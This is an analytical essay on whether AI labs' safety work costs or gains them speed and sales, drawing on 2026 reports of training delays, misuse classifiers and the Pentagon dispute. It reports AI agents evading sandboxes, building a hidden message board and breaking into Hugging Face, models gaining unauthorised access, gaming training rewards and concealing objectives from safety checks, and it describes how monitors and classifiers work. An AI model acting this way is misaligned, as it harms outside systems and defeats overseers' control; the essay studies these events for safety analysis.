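A developer first trains a language model to continue passages from a huge collection of writing, and the model learns to imitate all of them, including the misleading and abusive ones. At this stage it also doesn't reliably follow instructions. It may follow a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this in three steps. First, people wrote roughly 13,000 examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked different answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

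People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those from GPT-3, OpenAI's existing model, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when each request to GPT-3 included a few worked examples.

A model with a hundredth of the parameters is also much cheaper to run, so the alignment tax here was strongly negative. It wasn't negative for every task, because feedback training can weaken skills that the raters don't ask about. The researchers limited that loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. The comparison also somewhat favoured InstructGPT because it measured the human preferences that InstructGPT was trained to satisfy, though companies want their products to satisfy those preferences too.

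The method spread because it turned a text predictor into an assistant that people could use without special skill, so even labs with no particular interest in safety had good reason to copy it. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT later in 2022, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes it as a normal part of building an assistant.

Supporters of the good brakes argument can fairly count InstructGPT as a success. Critics may overlook similar successes because a safety technique that earns back its cost soon becomes standard, and people stop thinking of it as a safety measure. The practices that labs still argue about are therefore more likely to be the expensive ones, so InstructGPT's success is poor evidence that they will also earn back their cost.

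### Flattery

A reward model trained on people's judgments can learn to favour flattery along with helpfulness. Raters reward what pleases them, and an answer that agrees with them may please them more than one that corrects them. However, feedback training may not be the only reason that chatbots flatter.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how this flattery affects people's choices. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each was leaning. Participants then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to flatter more.

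The ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet its advice brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, and it made their answers more accurate when the question had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the advice to push people further apart.

Participants found the more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed a little less willing to use it again, though that difference could more easily be due to chance. The researchers also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time.

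So labs don't seem to gain customers by making their models flatter people more. But no participant tried a chatbot that flattered less than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that current models already provide about as much validation as users like. If they are right, a lab that removed the flattery would make its model's advice more balanced but might lose some sales.

Users can at least partly detect flattery, but they may not notice other faults. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned share sale that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Feedback from raters can't reliably remove a fault they don't see, and customers who also miss it have no reason to prefer a model without it.

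### Filters that mainly add cost

A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful instructions better, so labs add further safeguards. One is a misuse classifier, an AI system that checks conversations and blocks those where the user seems to want help with, for example, a biological weapon. It doesn't improve the model's answers to other users, and it uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

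In January 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that its system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The system also raised the share of requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. A year later, an Anthropic team that included Sharma acknowledged that the extra computing and refusals had made the system less practical to deploy.

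In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a classifier that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often as in the older system, although the counts were small (2 in 226,000 attempts versus 13 in 695,000). But it cost about 50% more to run.

The researchers then reduced the computing needed in two ways. A classifier that uses less computing now screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a second classifier that uses more. If the first uses a third as much computing per conversation as the second, checking 100 conversations takes about as much computing as running the second on 43 of them. The researchers also added probes, which need hardly any extra computing because they are simple calculations on signals the model already produces internally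 while it writes an answer.

The finished system used a fortieth of the computing of the interim version. Starting from the 2025 figure of 23.7%, the interim version would have added about 36% to computing, and the finished one a little under 1%. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic was protecting different models by then. In a background trial on real traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with the earlier 0.38%. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so neither percentage is strictly an error rate.

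Protection did not weaken. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the finished system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight dangerous test questions in full detail.

The overhead of this safeguard therefore fell from 24% to 1% within a year, which is much easier for a lab to bear. But a rival with no classifier has no overhead and never blocks an innocent customer. The improvement lets the lab deploy faster than it could with the old classifier, but it makes deployment faster than having no classifier only if the lab would otherwise have held a model back because its classifiers were too weak.

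### Amodei's race to the top

A safeguard that costs money could still pay for itself if people rewarded the lab for having it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which is his idea of a race to the top.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how Anthropic's responsible practices can influence other companies. When a few recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once several have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

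This account comes from a chief executive whose company benefits if people believe it. New recruits may prefer to cite a principle rather than the salary, and a rival may be interested in a practice without adopting it. Amodei also makes a much stronger claim about recruits than about customers. Good recruits could help a lab develop models faster, but hiring them doesn't give the lab permission to sell those models.

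The race to the top also can't give a lab a lasting advantage if it works as Amodei hopes. Suppose a safety practice wins Anthropic some customers from OpenAI. If OpenAI copies it, the public is safer, but Anthropic loses its advantage and still has to pay for the practice. If OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic keeps the customers, but the rest of the industry is no safer.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He wants legislation that would bind every frontier lab. This suggests he thinks market rewards offset part of what labs give up for safety but are not enough to make them do everything they should.

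### What users pay for

There is little independent evidence on whether customers choose a lab for its safety. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

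Claude did much better in coding, where it was the main choice for 33% of those who used AI to code. A reputation for safety would presumably help it about equally with every kind of task, so its performance at coding is a better explanation. People may also have come to trust Claude by using it. Among people who knew of Claude, 76% of users and 41% of non-users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, but the survey can't show whether trust led people to start using it.

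Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. They would pay about $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, more than any other factor. These amounts may differ from what people would pay in reality. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

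All these features protect the person who pays. The survey didn't test whether users would pay for a safeguard that protects somebody else. The feature users would pay most for, keeping staff from reading their conversations, could even conflict with such a safeguard, because a lab that monitors its models for misuse may need staff to read suspicious conversations.

Anthropic's sales also suggest that performance matters more than a reputation for caution. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). That was slow by the company's standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were worse than their rivals in practical use. This is an informed opinion, and he mentions other possible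 causes, including the season.

Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how much it is willing to give up for safety. If Anthropic expected its caution to win customers, it would have good reason to tell investors so.

These sources contain little information about companies that buy AI for their staff or build products on it. McKinsey found that risk concerns hold back AI agents, but given whom it surveyed, that finding can't fill the gap.

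### The dispute with the US government

In early 2026 Anthropic lost a major customer over a safety practice. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump directed government agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do business with Anthropic.

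OpenAI almost immediately replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Elon Musk's company xAI soon agreed to supply its model Grok for classified systems, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. This looks like the opposite of a race to the top, but 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI claimed to have secured the safeguards that Anthropic had failed to get. Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms if that claim was true, but otherwise the refusal did little for the people the safeguards were meant to protect.

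Some consumers did reward Anthropic. On 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* shows that US deletions of ChatGPT's app rose by 295% that day from the day before. But Claude was only briefly at the top. Deletions are also normally few, and the 295% increase doesn't measure what share of ChatGPT's users left. In Zou's survey four months later, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for eight times as many people as Claude.

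Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. That request was still undecided on 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

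The effect on sales is hard to measure. In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao put the revenue at risk from military work alone at hundreds of millions, so most of the feared loss was from other customers. But by the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

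Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses to the court, and it survived the dispute. But its fast growth doesn't show that the dispute was harmless, since sales might have grown faster without it. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors in October that customers might still delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Part of the loss may have come more from politics than from the refusal itself. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms also can't order other companies to avoid that supplier. Even so, the refusal led the government to close a market to Anthropic, while the good brakes argument predicts that safety will open markets.

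### Reliability and other people's safety

The judges in Washington disagreed about whether Anthropic's restrictions made it a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted that the restrictions could make Claude unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk. The Pentagon saw the restriction on autonomous weapons as a possible cause of failures, but Anthropic had justified it partly on reliability grounds, saying that AI wasn't yet dependable enough for such weapons.

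Most companies that buy an AI agent want it to finish its tasks, keep secrets and not delete important files. They suffer most of the damage if the agent fails, and they can compare several agents in a trial, so labs have a commercial reason to improve this kind of safety.

A misuse classifier mostly protects people who aren't the lab's customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer spends $1 million a year on a model and that a classifier adds 1%, or $10,000, to the bill. The classifier prevents an average of $50,000 in harm a year, but only $500 of that harm would have fallen on the customer. The benefit to society is five times the classifier's cost, yet the customer would be $9,500 a year better off with a rival that doesn't have one. This is a more extreme version of the problem with the driver who bears only a quarter of the loss from an accident, since the customer bears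 only 1% of the harm.

The law can shift some of that harm back to the buyer. A hospital that could be sued when an AI system injures a patient has a reason to ask for safeguards that protect patients. Liability works less well for the disasters that worry labs most, because nobody could easily trace a biological attack to the hospital's choice of supplier. Insurers could charge careless labs more, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, as Nolan reports.

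Customers sometimes care about harm to other people, as the downloads in February suggest. But those customers knew about Anthropic's refusal because the president had publicly attacked the company for it. They are much less likely to hear that a lab has improved its classifiers, and if the classifiers work well, most customers will never notice a difference.

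## How much time has safety work cost or saved the frontier labs?

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training or releases for safety reasons in 2026. The delays whose length they disclosed ranged from a few days to at least six weeks. The time saved by safety work is harder to measure. The best evidence is an accident at OpenAI, which lost weeks of training after its agents broke into another company's systems. Some of its staff had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in.

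The two labs reported the following delays in 2026, directly or through journalists. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks.

| When | Lab | What waited | How long | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training of Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training discarded | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Flawed tasks were getting through its checks |
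| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and its next model's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its own models' unauthorised actions |
| August | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Extra tests of its hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Open-ended | Agents went beyond their instructions on government websites |
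| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | Concern about unauthorised behaviour |
| Disclosed in November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Not stated | Its misuse classifiers weren't good enough |
| Disclosed in November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing and monitoring |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

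Adding up these delays would be misleading because some overlapped, and stopping one kind of training slows a lab less than stopping all of it. The labs also chose which delays to make public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. A lab might call an ordinary schedule change a safety delay to look careful, or keep quiet about a real safety delay to reassure investors.

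### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model in November. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that it would start in January instead, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

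He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems right if the release slips by the full six weeks, since that is nearly half the lead of a lab three months ahead of its closest rival.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If that estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress on those tasks in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier.

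But the release may slip by less than six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The effect also depends on what else the model has to wait for. Suppose the model would have been ready 20 weeks after a November start, but the safeguards it needs will take 24 weeks. A six-week delay would make the model ready in week 26, so the release would slip by only two weeks, from week 24 to week 26.

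Customers have seen no gap in releases so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay will affect a model that customers wouldn't have had until 2027 anyway.

Outsiders can't easily check how much of the delay is due to safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, access much like an employee's. They may be able to confirm that pretraining starts in January, but they would find it harder to establish when it would have started without safety concerns.

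Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, so investors didn't seem alarmed. The rise doesn't show that the market rewards caution, as supporters of the good brakes argument might conclude, because the shares had been trading for only 11 days and investors may have been responding to other news. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports had just appeared that Anthropic would publish a paper on how its models can break encryption.

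### Staff and internal use

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment and security when Amodei announced that it was moving more than 100 others. If 100 people each spend six weeks on safety, that is about 11.5 person-years not spent making models more capable.

Some of that work may protect Anthropic's lead. Gangwar reports that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If a thief had used one of them to steal a frontier model, Anthropic might have lost far more than six weeks. But nobody has published how many of the 18,000 were serious enough to allow that, and a company that looks for security issues will find many minor ones.

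Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei didn't say how long the limits lasted. A delay like this mainly slows development, because labs use their newest models to help build the next ones.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This should delay progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. They lose a little over two days if the new model would make them 20% faster, and seven if it would make them twice as fast. The delay is therefore small for now, but it will grow if each new model is a much better researcher than the last.

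### When a better filter means an earlier release

The most useful case for testing the good brakes argument is Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Johnson conflates this pause with the six-week delay, which applies to pretraining. Amodei didn't give a length for the release pause.

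Better classifiers would have let Anthropic release those models sooner, but only because it had set itself a release gate. A rival with the same models and classifiers but no gate could have released them immediately.

Whether the gate slowed Anthropic down overall depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a gate delays a release by six weeks, and a serious case of misuse would force the lab to withdraw its models for 26 weeks. The gate saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of such a case by more than 23 percentage points. If it lowers the chance by five points, it saves an average of 1.3 weeks but adds six weeks of delay. Waiting may still be the right decision to protect people outside the lab, but that is a separate argument from the good brakes one.

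The length of a pause also depends on when the safety work began. Suppose a model takes 20 weeks to train and its classifiers take 20 weeks to build. The gate causes no delay if the lab starts both together, but it delays the model by ten weeks if work on the classifiers starts in week 10. Anthropic learned too late to avoid launch delays that its classifiers were inadequate. Part of the delay may therefore have come from poor planning, or from models that improved faster than the company expected. A lab committed to keeping its gate can go faster by starting its safety work earlier, and this modest version of the good brakes argument seems sound.

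Better safety work shortens a delay that ends when the lab meets a standard, but it can't shorten a fixed delay such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means giving labs enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar rather than fixing the length of a delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### A gate that the lab can move

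A lab can also end a delay by lowering its standard. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Firstpost quoted its co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan also doubted that Anthropic would help anyone by stopping training models.

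That decision counts against the good brakes argument. Anthropic wants other labs to copy its safety practices, yet it regarded its promise to stop as a burden that its competitors didn't share. Nine months later it delayed its next model, so it evidently objected to the obligation more than to the delay. In a race, a lab benefits from being free to pause when it is ahead, because a fixed promise might force it to stop just as a rival catches up.

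However, customers and governments can't rely on a pause that the lab is free to skip. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A voluntary pause with no fixed conditions therefore probably does less to win permission from others.

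Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up part of its lead by choice is also open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage. But he says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

### Releasing to a few customers first

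OpenAI held back finished models well before 2026. According to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, in the newsletter mtslive, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of malicious use and later delayed GPT-4 for seven months for alignment testing. It was probably able to wait longer for GPT-4 because fewer companies were close behind it then.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for a much shorter time. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have a "critical" level of hacking ability under its safety framework, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. OpenAI slowed the release to add more tests, then released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so the delay after the finding lasted at most 27 days. OpenAI released Astra with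 some problems unsolved, acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor in some tests and calling the decline serious.

OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their systems, and promised that paying customers would get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities. Semafor compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a line of models that also has strong hacking skills.

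Restricted releases fit the engineering route fairly well, because limiting who can use a model makes an early release less dangerous. Whether they speed up deployment depends on what the lab would have done otherwise. The restrictions on Astra let OpenAI release the model sooner if it would otherwise have kept it to itself for several more months, but only made most customers wait if it would otherwise have released it to everyone on 3 September.

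### What the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They turned an internal service for installing software into a shared message board, and also used it to reach the internet. Agents that were stuck on their tasks then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, to look for solutions. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

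OpenAI lost research time because of the break-in, though its products and customers' data weren't affected. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and described the effect on frontier research as "great cost and delays".

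OpenAI would have lost some of that time even if no agent had broken into Hugging Face. It attributed the slowdown both to the break-in and to Astra's hacking ability, which would have required stricter security anyway. The break-in may have brought forward work that OpenAI was going to need within months.

OpenAI's releases seem to have slowed as well. When Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, this time after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI set no end date and said it expected to have to pause again in future.

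A few days later, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The Hugging Face agents had also persisted with tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI might have avoided the September delays if it had already known how to prevent this kind of behaviour, though the delays shouldn't be counted as time lost to the July break-in.

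### Would prevention have been cheaper?

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the break-in. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

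OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but didn't use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though the team would still have had to act in time to stop them. The version available in July might have done worse, since OpenAI improved the system with hindsight during the investigation.

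OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If that inference is a fifth of the lab's total computing, monitoring takes up 4% of the total, or about two weeks' worth a year. If monitoring prevented one two-week pause each year, it would save at most as much computing as it used, because the pause stopped only part of the lab's training.

Beyond the two-week pause, OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run, moved staff and rebuilt much of its research security in a hurry. Prevention probably would have taken less work, particularly if someone had followed up what the team saw in May, which might have taken a few people a few days. This episode is the best evidence for the setback route in the labs' record.

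OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This safeguard would have taken little work to add, but it would have been difficult to use in these tests because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what the models were capable of.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A settlement or court order could impose requirements that delay models, though a lawsuit doesn't delay them by itself. Having to pay damages would also give OpenAI a stronger selfish reason to prevent another accident.

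### How far the damage spread

OpenAI's accident also slowed Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

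Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, as a result, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to catch and block escape attempts. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

We can't tell from this which lab lost more. Anthropic's pause may have been longer than OpenAI's, but it covered only the riskier training tasks. Because Anthropic paused too, OpenAI lost less ground to it than it otherwise would have. The setback spread because competitors had a similar fault, as with the nuclear plants after Three Mile Island. Both labs identified reinforcement learning as a source of the problem, since models can learn to earn rewards by cheating. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier lab should act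 as if the break-in had happened to it.

There is little evidence that it slowed other labs. Axios quoted an unnamed source who said the incident had started a broader shift in thinking about how to scale AI safely. But Anthropic was only the second leading lab to reveal a pause in training, though models from Google and Meta had also escaped their test environments, as Johnson notes. Rojas writes that Google kept up frequent updates. If Google didn't slow its training, both OpenAI and Anthropic lost ground to it.

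### Repairs that came before the accidents

Anthropic had already spent time that year dealing with the cheating that both labs later blamed. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards in training. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

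The loss was small because Anthropic noticed early. If a fault appears on day 20 of a 60-day training run, a lab that notices on day 23 has to repeat three days, while a lab that notices on day 60 has to repeat 40. Good monitoring then saves 37 days, but only if the lab would otherwise have repeated the training rather than released a flawed model. Anthropic detected a tendency to cheat in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, only late in training, and it released that model anyway.

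By spring, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the tasks, including some that were broken and some that a model could pass by cheating. Repairing these tasks probably made the models more useful as well as safer, since a model learns little of value from a broken task. This would be the quality route at work, but Anthropic published no estimate of how much its models improved.

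In the same month, it paused most new product features and began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. Customers faced delays to new features rather than new models.

Anthropic suspects that the work on training tasks prevented worse incidents. To test how much cheating matters, it trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less.

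Because Anthropic compared the model with an earlier version, this is strong evidence that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behaviour. It's much weaker evidence that the spring repairs saved time. To show that, Anthropic would need to know how likely an accident like OpenAI's would have been without the repairs, and how long the resulting pause would have lasted. The repairs also didn't prevent the incidents it reported in July, which happened in tests on another company's systems.

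### Models that stay inside the labs

The longest delays may be to models that have no release date. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and said many employees no longer believe the labs can release them safely. Some employees want to reserve such models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases.

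Safety concerns explain only part of the gap between internal and public models. Labs have better models in development than on sale because finishing and testing a model takes time. Keeping a model inside the company also doesn't prevent every accident. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

If a lab is holding back a model only because it can't control it, a technique that made the model controllable would bring its release forward, perhaps by many months. The good brakes argument would then apply to the lab's most valuable product. But the argument would still depend on the lab refusing to release the model without that technique, and employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

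## When would a lab racing its rivals gain speed from safety?

Safety work makes a lab faster on average if it takes less time than it saves. Suppose the work takes t weeks and cuts the chance of a setback lasting S weeks by d. It then saves an average of d × S weeks, so the lab gains time if d × S is more than t. Anthropic expects to delay its next model by at least six weeks. If safety work takes six weeks and an accident would stop a lab for 30, the work has to cut the chance of that accident by more than 20 percentage points. A lab with only a 15% chance of such an accident can't save six weeks on average this way, even if the work removes the risk completely. Weeks saved in other ways, such as through quicker approval from a customer, add to d × S.

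A lab in a race also cares about its lead over its rivals. Suppose the accident would also delay the rivals by 24 weeks, perhaps because they find the same fault in their own models. The careless lab then loses only six weeks of its lead. Cutting the chance of the accident by 20 points saves 1.2 weeks of lead on average, but the safety work takes six weeks. Even if that work prevented an accident that was otherwise certain, the lab would only break even.

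For a lab that cares about its lead, the test becomes:

d × (own setback − rivals' setback) > own safety time − rivals' safety time

If a common rule makes every lab do the same six weeks of work, the right-hand side is zero and no lab loses any of its lead.

A lab that mainly wants to be first can benefit from safety work even if the work slows it down on average. Suppose a lab is 12 weeks ahead and has a 20% chance of an accident that would delay it by 30 weeks without affecting its rivals. Six weeks of safety work would halve that chance, which saves three weeks on average, so the work would delay the lab by a net three weeks on average. But it would also raise the lab's chance of staying ahead from 80% to 90%, because the lab would still be six weeks ahead after the work unless it had an accident. If its lead were only four weeks, the same work would put it behind even without an accident.

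### Races in which safety costs speed

Economists and AI researchers have built more detailed models of such races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), one of the earliest, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

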